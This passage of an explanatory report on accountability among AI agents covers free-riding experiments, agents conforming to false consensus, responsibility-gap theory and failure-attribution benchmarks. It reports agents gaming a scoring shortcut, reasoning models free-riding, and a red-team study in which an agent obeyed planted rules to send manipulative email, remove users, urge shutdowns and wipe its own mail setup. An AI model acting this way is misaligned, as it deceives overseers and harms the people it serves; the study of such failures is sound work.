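The agents had found a shortcut, because the unsafe option in the standard game always has the highest value. No agent is told this, but the optimiser could infer it from many scored rounds, and all three instruction sets it wrote for Muse directed the agent to avoid the highest-valued option and take the next. Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the game. Team success fell to 12.5% when the position of the unsafe option no longer depended on its value, and to zero when the lowest-valued option was unsafe. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded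 in 89.1% and 100% of those games, respectively.

A manager who looked only at team success would have concluded that the optimised agents were perfect. A manager could easily make the same mistake with the three firms, because their orders usually go well even without checks. A low failure rate may mean that the checks work or that there were few faults to catch. To find out which, the manager needs a record of whether the agents checked, or a test with a deliberately planted fault.

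Average figures can hide this too. Opus also reached 100% team success with GEPA, and checked about one third of the time on average, but one of GEPA's three sets of instructions made it check every time and the other two made it check almost never.

### Rewarding the check that made a difference

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT (Counterfactual Replay for Evidence-Driven Information Transfer), uses GEPA to propose new instructions but evaluates them differently. Like GEPA, it changes only a model's instructions, not its weights.

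CREDIT first makes four copies of each practice game that look the same to the agents but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on appearances can succeed in every copy. It then replays each copy with and without an agent's check and compares the scores, after subtracting the query cost and the reward the agent gave up. The agent receives credit only if it checked in all four copies and each check raised the score.

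CREDIT's standard is demanding because the credit for a check is based on the worst case. When both agents check and choose correctly, the average score is 0.55. If one of them does not check and its partner guesses wrongly, the score is 0.20, so the check added 0.35. If the partner guesses correctly, the score is 0.775, so the check lowered the score by 0.225. Because of this second case, the check receives no credit.

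It therefore does not rely on this credit alone. Separate stages teach the agent when to check, then how to report what it found, then how to use a warning, and a last stage combines all three. In the three runs with Opus, the credit in the last stage was zero, and the program stopped because the instructions already met its other requirements. The agent probably learned most of what it needed in the earlier stages of those runs. Opus needed little help, since it already checked in 90% of cases.

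With CREDIT's instructions, the two large models, Muse and Opus, checked and succeeded every time, wherever the unsafe option was. The smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B checked in 99% of cases in the standard game, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2%, mainly because agents misreported or ignored what the checks had found.

CREDIT's instructions also made agents check when there was nothing to gain. If the unsafe option is also the lowest-valued one, a sensible agent would never choose it, so a warning is worthless. Muse still checked every time, although only 7.3% of its checks improved the result, and none of Opus's did. In the purchasing example, such an agent would spend $4 checking every order, including those that carry no risk. That may be reasonable for the sake of reliability when a loss is expensive, but it is more effort than is efficient.

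### Public-goods games

Economists have long studied free-riding with public-goods games, in which each player decides how much to put into a common fund that pays out equally to everyone. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran one with language models early that year. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gave it.

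Before each round, an agent also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, it could spend one token to take three from another member or to give another member one. Sanctioning raises its own free-rider problem, because the agent that punishes spends its own token and everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows.

The table gives the results for some of the models and for people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues with a similar design:

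| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Contributed 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 0.22 |
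| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.88 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the conventional models, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. o1-mini's written reasons described contributing nothing as the way to maximise its own payoff.

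That conclusion is sound, but it does not support the stronger claim in the paper's title, that reasoning corrupts. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in the company's training could explain the result. Across the three settings of o3-mini, which differ only in how much the model reasons, average contributions rose with more reasoning. This is evidence against the title's claim, but it is also weak, because the highest setting was run only once.

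Defining a free-rider as an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer also leaves out incentives. An agent that always contributed zero would qualify even if contributing were profitable. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) comes closer to the behavioural definition because it varied the multiplier from 1.1 to 2.9. Versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT all cooperated more when the multiplier was higher. But cooperation often collapsed faster when the game was in Vietnamese than when it was in English, although the payoffs were the same.

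Experiments from 2026 do not show a general slide into free-riding among AI agents. People usually start a public-goods game by contributing a fair amount and then give less each round. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), only one of eleven models followed this pattern. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, and three contributed the same amount. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested models from several providers and generations and found that they differ in how much they cooperate. A result from one model is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave, even if the other is the same company's next release.

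Sanctions worked badly in the newer experiments, although people usually contribute more in such games when they can punish one another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies*, the models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84. The correlation does not establish which came first, because falling contributions could also provoke punishment.

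*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared games with and without punishment. In people, the option to punish raises final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but it produced no gain in language models of any size tested. The models often punished the wrong players. Revenge cannot explain this, because they already did so in the first round, before anyone had been punished. The paper treats this finding about targets as provisional until others replicate it.

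Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that models preferred rewards to punishments, so all three experiments at least show that language models do not use sanctions as people do. A system that relies on agents to discipline one another needs its own test, because results from human groups do not apply to it.

### Agreeing with the other agents

In psychology, the *bystander effect* is people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present. Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, report a similar effect in language models, which they call "cognitive loafing". However, their experiment mostly measures conformity rather than withheld effort.

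In an experiment with 22,500 trials, three models had to work out an identification number by linking three facts scattered through 500 tokens of log entries. The prompt always contained a wrong number too. In some versions, it also included a statement that one or more named AI auditors would evaluate the model's answer. When the prompt named two or more auditors, it added that they had all agreed on the wrong number. No auditors actually took part. The background text came from three existing benchmarks.

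In eight of the nine combinations of model and background text, adding one auditor changed accuracy by at most four percentage points, which suggests that the presence of others did not in itself reduce effort. Accuracy dropped when two auditors had supposedly agreed on the wrong answer. With text from SWE-bench, a set of software problems, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 100% with no auditors to 23% with two. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell less, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never adopted the wrong answer in any condition.

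GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same material recovered from 23% with two auditors to 37% with five. If the cause were diluted responsibility, accuracy should have fallen further as the group grew. The model also often cited the facts needed for the right answer in its reasoning before reporting the wrong one, so in those cases it had done the work but did not use the result.

One result does look like withheld effort. With text from Multi-Challenge, a set of long conversations, a single auditor who had expressed no opinion reduced GPT-5.4's accuracy from 98% to 25%. The model seldom adopted the wrong number and more often gave no correct answer at all, which Shehata and Li call disengagement. However, the experiment did not vary the cost of effort or the model's share of the benefit, so it cannot show whether the model was responding to either.

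The three firms would find conformity harder to notice than a skipped check. B's agent might check an order and find a problem, but approve the order anyway after learning that A's and C's agents had approved it. B would have paid its $4, and its log would show a check. Making B bear the whole loss would not directly change this, but asking its agent for a verdict before showing it the others' verdicts would remove the pressure to conform.

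### From stated payoffs to deployed agents

In all these games, the prompt describes the situation in a few lines. In Malenfant's scripted test, the prompt also states the agent's payoffs and instructs it to pursue its private payoff, so Sol is following instructions when it declines to check with a share of 0.40. The experiment shows that a capable model can work out a free-rider's best move and carry it out precisely, but not that the model would look for such opportunities by itself.

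An agent seldom sees figures like these. B's purchasing agent has instructions from B, some tools and perhaps a spending limit, but it probably does not know that B would bear only a third of a loss. If it skips a check, B's instructions are the more likely reason. Malenfant also cites work by Saig and colleagues (2024) on a company that sells text generation and secretly uses a cheaper model than its customer expects. In that case it is the company that saves effort, even though its agent may be doing its best.

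The scripted results suggest what would happen if B told its agent everything. Under an equal split, B's share of the loss is too small to justify a $4 check. An agent that behaved like Sol or Nemotron would skip the check, in line with B's incentive. An agent that behaved like Fable would spend B's money for the benefit of A and C, which would give B a reason to replace it with a more obedient one.

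That prediction could easily fail, because Fable's own behaviour reversed when a real partner replaced the scripted one. Other details that should not matter, such as the language of the prompt, also affected how much models contributed. To find out whether a particular agent free-rides, an owner or customer would have to test it in its actual job. They would vary the price of a check and the owner's stated share of the loss, plant a few faults, and count how often the agent looks for them.

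## Diffuse responsibility and responsibility gaps

Suppose a test shows that Firm B's agent never looks for faults, and an order then loses $1,000. B is an obvious firm to question, but A and C may also have skipped their checks, and no single check would have ruled out the loss. Nobody may end up answering for the harm, either because too many parties share the responsibility or because none meets the conditions for it.

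### Too many parties or none

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended the point to computing in 1996, because large teams build software partly from other companies' components. Responsibility is then *diffuse*, meaning that several parties are each partly responsible, but it is unclear which of them should act or answer for the result.

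In a *responsibility gap*, no party meets the conditions for responsibility at all. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because that party can predict and control it. This is harder if the machine keeps changing its own behaviour. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) reports that Matthias thought nobody could predict such a machine, even in principle.

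Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the gap into four in 2021:

| Gap | Who is missing | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Nobody at A, B or C was careless or meant any harm |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the harm to those it affected | No engineer can tell the customer why B's agent picked that supplier |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain it to citizens | A city buys through the agents and cannot justify the purchase to residents |
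| Active responsibility | Someone who knows that prevention is their job and can do it | Each firm assumes that another firm is checking |

Closing one responsibility gap may leave another open. For example, a readable log of how B's agent chose the supplier would help B explain the loss but would not make anyone at B culpable.

### Who could have prevented the harm

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses one definition of responsibility to describe both gaps and diffusion. In its model, the parties act in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. A party is responsible for a harm that happened if it had an action that would have prevented the harm, whatever the later parties did.

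In one example, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die only if both pollute it. Both factories pollute, and the fish die. Each factory is responsible because it could have saved the fish by not polluting, but each can also blame the other.

The opposite example is a prisoner on death row. In many US states, the prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both support the petition. If both would refuse, neither is responsible under the definition. The board could not have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, because the governor might still have refused, and the governor has no power to help once the board has refused.

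| | Two factories | Clemency |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes to cause the harm | Both parties acting badly | Either party acting badly |
| Who could have prevented it, if both act badly | Each of them | Neither of them |
| Result | Diffusion | Gap |

The three firms resemble the clemency case, because ruling out a loss takes all three checks. Suppose the firms act in order and can see one another's checks. C can guarantee a good result only if A and B have both checked. If A skips its check and the loss occurs, no firm was in a position to rule it out, so none of them is responsible, including A.

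That is hard to accept as an account of blame. Under a milder definition, a party would be responsible if it could have reduced the risk at a reasonable cost. Every firm that skipped a $4 check would then be responsible, so this would be a case of diffuse responsibility rather than a responsibility gap.

Jiang and Naumov base their definition on a principle from a 1969 article by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. Frankfurt was arguing against the principle. He imagined a man who chooses to do wrong, unaware that somebody will force him if he hesitates. The man could not have avoided the act but still seems to blame for it. One could say the same of a board and a governor who both choose to refuse. Jiang and Naumov acknowledge a rival view that both are responsible, because each took a step that guaranteed the execution.

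### The cost of a single responsible party

Changing the order in which parties act can sometimes remove a gap. Jiang and Naumov describe a dance team of one woman, Ann, and two men, Bob and Charles. The team avoids disqualification if at least one of the men wears the same colour as Ann. If all three choose at once and neither man matches Ann, there is a gap, because none of them could have guaranteed a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she alone can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible if there isn't one.

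Jiang and Naumov prove that if a procedure has neither responsibility gaps nor diffusion and harm is possible, some party must at some point have the power to guarantee a good outcome. Once that party has acted, no later party can change the result. Which party holds this power may depend on what happened earlier.

This rules out a backup. If C had a final check that could catch every fault, C alone would be responsible for a loss. If a bank could also recognise and block every bad payment after C had approved it, the customer would be safer, but C and the bank would both be responsible. Most customers would presumably still want the second safeguard, even if it led to some argument about who should have used it.

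A gap-free procedure can concentrate a great deal of power in one party. Jiang and Naumov cite work by Naumov and Tao (2025) on decisions made over several rounds in which all parties act at once. If everyone has full information, the gap-free procedures are exactly the "elected dictatorships", in which one party always reaches a point where it can settle the outcome either way. Jiang and Naumov add that procedures in which parties act one after another allow more variety.

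Checking a large system for gaps is also hard. A computer can quickly check a complete table of outcomes, but with 30 agents and two options each, the table has more than a billion rows. A formula can describe the same system compactly, but checking it means determining whether, for every course of events that ends in harm, some party had an action that would have prevented the harm however the others responded later. This problem is Π₃-complete, and no known method solves it quickly in every case. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, which is one level easier but still hard. Surprisingly, checking that a system has neither problem is also Π₂-complete.

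### The accountability horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga go further and claim that once AI agents are autonomous enough, there is no legitimate way to divide responsibility among individuals. They call this threshold the *accountability horizon*. The claim applies to systems in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop, such as when a physician reviews an AI system's treatment recommendation and the physician's notes then feed back into the diagnostic model.

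They measure autonomy in four ways, but the theorem uses only two of them:

executive autonomy = 1 − P(the agent's action is one its supervisor would approve)

epistemic autonomy = 1 − I(agent's beliefs; supervisor's beliefs) / H(agent's beliefs)

H is the uncertainty about what the agent believes, and I is how much that uncertainty falls if one knows what the supervisor believes. The other two measures are how far the agent's goals differ from the supervisor's and how often the agent starts conversations with others unprompted. Each agent's *compound autonomy* is its executive autonomy multiplied by its epistemic autonomy. L is the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent in the loop.

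The theorem places four conditions on a legitimate division of responsibility:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only a party whose action affected the outcome can bear responsibility |
| Foreseeability | A party's share cannot exceed the probability it could have given the outcome, knowing what it knew |
| Non-vacuity | At least one party bears more than a trivial share |
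| Completeness | The shares add up to 100% |

The proof considers an outcome that depends only on the k members of the loop, so that nobody else can bear any responsibility for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − L. The members' shares therefore add up to at most:

k × (1 − L)

Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible if:

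L > 1 − 1/k

With three members, the threshold is about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga apply it to a hypothetical hospital, where L is 0.175, and a hypothetical trading firm, where L is 0.621. If the trading agents became slightly more autonomous and L rose to 0.70, the shares could add up to at most 90%, leaving at least 10% of the responsibility unassigned.

These autonomy scores are invented. Tibebu and Shemtaga also generated 3,000 random systems and found unassigned responsibility in exactly those above the threshold. They calculated the unassigned amount with the formula from the proof, so the match with the proof confirms only the arithmetic. They say the experiments test internal consistency, not whether the model fits real systems.

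### Does each premise hold?

The step from autonomy to foreseeability fails. If L were 1, this step would imply that no member could give the outcome a probability above zero. But a hospital that knows its system makes a certain error in 2% of cases can give that error a 2% probability, however little it understands the system's reasoning. The theorem's bound leaves out this base rate, although an inequality in the paper's appendix includes it. If an outcome occurs 40% of the time, three members could each foresee it with a probability of 40%. Their shares could then total 120%, so the impossibility result fails at every level of autonomy.

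For rare harms, the foreseeability condition has the opposite defect, because it makes full accountability impossible even without autonomous AI. When none of the three firms checks, the chance of a loss is 3%. No firm could have given it a higher probability, so each can bear at most 3% of the responsibility, and at least 91% goes unassigned. The same would be true of three human clerks. The firms work in a chain with no loop, which Tibebu and Shemtaga say is always governable. But their proof that legitimate divisions exist below the threshold assumes that the foreseeable shares add up to at least 100%, and here they add up to 9%.

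This differs from ordinary judgements of responsibility, in which a driver who runs a red light can be fully responsible for a crash even though a crash was unlikely. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite proportional causation, a legal idea under which liability depends on the probability that the defendant's action caused a harm that has already happened, not on the probability beforehand that the harm would happen. If the $1,000 loss occurs after all three firms skip their checks, each missing check accounts for one of the three percentage points of risk, so each firm's share is one third and the shares add up to 100%.

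Requiring a causal contribution is more reasonable, but the model leaves out some important causes. It treats the network of people and agents as fixed, so it does not count the decision to connect them as an action. A hospital manager who set up the loop, or who could switch it off, affected the outcome and could bear a share of the responsibility.

The completeness condition treats responsibility as a fixed quantity to divide. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that courts can instead hold each of several defendants liable for the whole harm. They also consider weaker conditions. If only half of the responsibility needs an owner, the threshold for three members rises to 0.833. They concede that the impossibility disappears if it is enough that the group as a whole caused the outcome, as in some traditions of collective responsibility.

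The formula's threshold rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten, so a larger group is easier to hold accountable because more members can take a share. This is odd, since Thompson worried that more contributors make responsibility harder to assign.

Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that audits and transparency cannot solve the problem at a given level of autonomy. But by their own measure, a tool that helps a supervisor predict an agent reduces the agent's autonomy, and so can bring a system back below the autonomy threshold. Their conclusion therefore applies only to tools that give the supervisor no new information. The theorem is a reason not to limit each party's responsibility to what it could predict, but it does not prove that autonomous agents are ungovernable.

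### Taking on responsibility in advance

One response to the responsibility gap is that responsibility can come with a role. In the literature that Cranefield and Oren review, accountability often begins when one party gives decision-making power to another, which must later justify how it used that power. The second party can cite mitigating circumstances, so it need not have foreseen everything.

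The three firms could agree that C will answer to the customer for every order. The customer then knows whom to approach, even if the cause of a loss is never clear. If C must also pay for losses, it will want compensation of about $24 per task, the expected cost when one firm bears the whole loss and cannot see the other checks.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) assigns responsibility at each handoff through its "Downstream Principle", under which a party that accepts another's output is responsible for accepting it. If a language model recommends a bad action, the software that carries it out could have rejected it, and the owner of that software is ultimately responsible for it. In the purchasing chain, B would be responsible for relying on A's order, and C for paying the supplier that B picked. C therefore has a reason to ask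 for evidence of the earlier checks.

However, the customer is furthest downstream, and Burgess gives end users the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. The customer cannot see any of the checks, so applying the principle to the end of the chain can place responsibility on the party least able to prevent the loss.

The law can also require a party to pay for a harm even if that party took every reasonable care. Under this rule, called *strict liability*, somebody can owe the $1,000 even if nobody was careless.

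Some philosophers doubt that AI creates a serious responsibility gap. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite Peter Königs, who questions whether such gaps are a problem, and Daniel Tigard, who proposes a forward-looking kind of responsibility aimed at correction. In their description, sceptics hold that existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty.

The sceptics are most convincing about explanation, correction and payment, which people can assign in advance. People cannot assign culpability this way, because agreeing to pay for a loss does not make a firm guilty. Many accidents have no culprit, so this gap may be tolerable. But the philosopher John Danaher has warned of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for a harm a machine caused and find nobody who deserves it.

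### Blaming the nearest human

People may then punish someone who does not deserve it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator of an automated system a *moral crumple zone*. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, an operator who had little control over a failure takes the blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

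Tibebu and Shemtaga describe how an organisation could deliberately create a crumple zone by naming a human overseer and giving her a share of the responsibility, whether or not she affected the outcome. They point out that this would satisfy their completeness condition but violate their conditions on causation and foreseeability.

The could-have-prevented definition can have the same effect if people apply it carelessly. For example, a clerk might have to approve every order from the three firms' agents, with ten seconds for each order and no information about the supplier. She could prevent any given loss by refusing the order, but she cannot tell which orders to refuse, so she could avoid every loss only by rejecting everything. Jiang and Naumov's model assumes that each party knows everything that happened earlier, and the clerk does not. Before blaming her, an investigator should ask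 whether she had the time, information and authority to refuse.

Burgess also warns against the instinct to look for a human scapegoat, since there may be no traceable link between an agent's decision and any particular person. But not everyone connected to a failure should be excused. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, did not know that the token his coding agent found could delete data, but he was responsible for a company that had chosen to use the agent.

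### Agents that set one another off

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes how such failures happen among working agents. Over two weeks in early 2026, twenty researchers interacted with six agents, often trying to make them misbehave. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat service and control of their own virtual computers. People initiated most of the agents' actions. The researchers were looking for individual failures, so the study gives no failure rates.

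In one test, a researcher who owned neither Ash nor Flux told the two agents to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

This loop has the same structure as the two-factory case. It continued only because both agents kept replying, so either could have ended it by staying silent. The researcher could also have stopped it. Ash and Flux appear to have had the same owner, though, so one person had the authority to stop both.

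Sharing an owner also helped two other agents, Doug and Mira. A researcher asked each of them to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later read each other's activity summaries, Doug warned that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira agreed to be more cautious and asked their owner for guidance.

A clearer case of influence between agents with different owners involved Ash and Jarvis. Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris, while Jarvis's official owner was a man the researchers had invented for a privacy test. Another researcher, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to it in its memory. Negev could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down.

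After Negev reminded it to check the constitution, Ash sent Flux a manipulative email. It also removed people from the server because they were on a list of banned members that Negev had planted. Without being told to, Ash then shared the constitution with Jarvis and explained its purpose. This spread the tampered rules to an agent that Chris did not own, although the case does not show Jarvis acting on them.

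Three people could have prevented this. Negev could have left the document alone, Chris could have stopped Ash from following rules that outsiders can edit, and whoever configured Jarvis could have told it to ignore rules from other agents. But only Negev knew about the edits, so he is the obvious person to hold responsible for them. Responsibility would be much harder to assign among the three if the harmful rule had been an honest mistake.

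Agents can also misplace blame. Another researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a made-up password and asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so after Natalie approved the plan twice, Ash wiped its own local email setup. The email remained on the provider's server, and Chris had to reinstall the setup by hand.

Ash later described the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shapira and colleagues then heard from acquaintances outside the lab that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing Natalie's password. Natalie had shared the password herself and asked Ash to delete it. The accusation did not mention Chris, the person who had actually lost something.

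## Tracing harm to an agent and its owner

One agent listed another, Ash, for "arrest" over a theft that never took place. *Attribution*, which is meant to prevent such mistakes, means establishing which step caused an outcome, which agent took that step, and who owns that agent. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A log may show that the fatal error came at step 16 without showing whose agent made it, and an agent's name is of little use to a customer who cannot find its owner.

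Reliable attribution would remove the obstacle in Holmstrom's theorem, which applies when payments can depend only on the team's output. Suppose A, B and C can find out after a loss which of them skipped a check, and agree to split the loss equally among those that did. A firm that skips its check then expects to pay $10 per task whatever the others do. It has a 1% chance of paying $1,000 if it alone skips, a 2% chance of paying $500 if one other firm does too, and a 3% chance of paying $333 if all three do. The check costs $4, so all three firms run it. They need no outside collector, and no one has to examine the records unless there is a loss.

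### Replaying a failure

One way to test whether a step caused a failure is *counterfactual replay*, which keeps everything before the step unchanged, replaces the faulty action with a correct one, and lets the agents continue from there. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as *decisive* if the task then succeeds.

A failed task can contain several decisive errors, so researchers usually look for the earliest. In an example from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a team of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists shared. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12. At step 16, another agent overlooked the film in tenth place, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Correcting either step 16 or step 19 would have produced the right answer, but the mistake began at step 16.

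Replay is harder when the agents have sent emails or paid suppliers, because someone must rebuild the situation in a safe copy. A successful replay may also be due to luck. Most of the three firms' orders go well even without checks, so a failed order would probably succeed if rerun, whatever anyone changed. An investigator has to reproduce the original conditions, including the bad luck, or compare many runs with and without the correction.

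Replay also produces strange results when a loss has several causes. Suppose A's agent orders the wrong part, B's agent has chosen a supplier that refuses returns, and C's agent has waived the refund. The firms lose the $1,000. Either B's or C's error would have been enough to stop them recovering the money, so the loss required A's error and at least one of the other two.

Correcting A's error would have saved the money, but correcting only B's or only C's would not have. With only B's corrected, C's agent would still have waived the refund. Replaying the events with one error corrected at a time therefore identifies A as the sole cause. If two errors could each have lost the $1,000 without the other, correcting only one would not save the money, and this method would identify no cause. According to several studies cited in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*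 (2026), a single labelled step is a poor description of many failures for this kind of reason.

### Dividing a loss among several causes

The *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, gives every contributor a share. It adds the contributors one at a time, in every possible order, and counts how often each one completes the outcome. Three errors have six possible orders:

| Order of the errors | Error that completes the loss |
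|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the loss in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so their shares of the $1,000 are $667, $167 and $167, after rounding.

Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, writes the same rule as a formula for a network of n agents:

share of agent i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

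The sum covers every group S that leaves out agent i, and |S| is the group's size. The value v(S) is 1 if the harm would still have happened with only that group's influence, and 0 if not. The number of orders grows quickly, to more than 3.6 million with ten agents, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

These shares measure causation. The formula does not account for instructions, knowledge or care, so a fair division of blame may be quite different. If A's agent misread a request that would have confused anyone, while C's agent waived the refund against a clear instruction, most people would blame C more than A, though A's causal share is four times as large.

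The shares also depend on how one counts the contributors. If one company owned both B and C, it and A would both be necessary for the loss, and each would owe $500. A would owe $167 less, although nobody had acted differently. If instead there were ten firms, and the loss required an error by A and at least one of the other nine, A's share would rise to 90% when all ten erred. A firm could therefore owe more because its partners were careless. Alqithami raises a related concern, that agents with less information or computing power may end up with unfair shares.

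### How often software finds the error

A person can sometimes find the decisive error by reading the log, but long logs take hours. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to test whether language models could do this instead. It contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), it has 184 logs, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from a hand-built system called Magentic-One. Human experts agreed on the labels over several rounds, so the choice of "decisive" step reflects their judgement of what a replay would have shown.

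*Agent accuracy* is how often a method identifies the right agent, and *step accuracy* is how often it identifies the exact step. An agent may act many times in one task, so a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step. In 2025, the best results were 53.5% agent accuracy and 14.2% step accuracy.

Results have improved considerably since then. In October 2026, Deng and colleagues reported that their method, DeFA, identified the responsible agent in 72.3% of cases and the exact step in 52.7%, ahead of the seven other methods they tested. DeFA first maps which steps used information from which earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their effects through the map, and asks a language model to choose among them. It improves most on finding the exact step, and its advantage is smaller when an answer within three steps is close enough. With the same underlying model, DeFA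 came that close in 71.7% of cases, compared with 68.5% when the model was shown the whole log and asked to find the error.

Tracing where information came from does not show which agent introduced an error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a program that correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the US presidents' birthplaces furthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error carried into the final answer. BLADE therefore checks selected handoffs for whether the receiving agent faithfully used what it received, introduced an error, passed one on, or repaired one. These audits raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over a dependency map alone.

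A suspicious handoff is still weak evidence by itself. When BLADE flagged a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive one in 11.9% of cases on Who&When and in 59.5% of cases on failures that researchers had planted in Magentic-One.

Planted errors are easier to find in general, as results on the newer benchmark Who&When Pro confirm:

| Method | Test | Agent | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
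| Best in 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| DeFA | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| BLADE | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When, hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| ReCast | Who&When, generated teams | – | 45.4% |
| ReCast | Who&When, hand-built system | – | 33.3% |
| DeFA | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| ReCast | Who&When Pro, after training on it | – | 91.4% |

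The last two rows probably overstate what these methods could do after a real failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a simple classifier picked the planted error in 95–100% of runs from two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro. The classifier read each step's reasoning without comparing it with other steps, so it must have recognised something about the planted text. Guo and colleagues found that the planted step could also be identified in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs because it was the only step that differed from the orchestrator's own record of its instructions, so they removed that record before testing.

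The natural failures in Who&When are a better guide, but there are only 184 of them, and failures are harder to locate in longer tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of long software-engineering runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. That accuracy would help a programmer who knows roughly where to look, but it would not settle a dispute between two firms whose agents acted one after the other.

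### How accurate a trace must be

A tracer that is sometimes wrong can still give the three firms a reason to check. Suppose it names one firm after each loss, and that firm pays the whole $1,000. When the tracer is wrong, it names a randomly chosen firm that did run its check.

If A and C check, skipping costs B an expected $10 multiplied by the tracer's accuracy, so B's $4 check is worthwhile if the accuracy is above 40%. If neither A nor C checks, the tracer may blame B even if B checks. Checking then costs B an expected $4 plus the tracer's error rate multiplied by $20 (2% of $1,000), while skipping costs it $10. B therefore checks only if the tracer is right more than 70% of the time.

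With the 53.5% accuracy of 2025, the firms could therefore end up either all checking or all skipping the check. With 72.3%, each firm would do better to check, regardless of what the others did. This comparison is loose because the benchmark failures are mostly misreadings and bad decisions, whereas a missing check should be easier to spot, provided somebody recorded whether it took place. A tracer with 72.3% accuracy would also send more than a quarter of its bills to the wrong firm, so few firms would sign a contract that relied on it.

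### Who stands behind the agent

Once the trace has reached B's agent, the customer still has to find B. This requires an *agent identifier*, a name or number that stays with the agent and can be traced to a person or company. Srinivasan argues that without an identifier, even perfect logs cannot connect a harmful act to the responsible developer.

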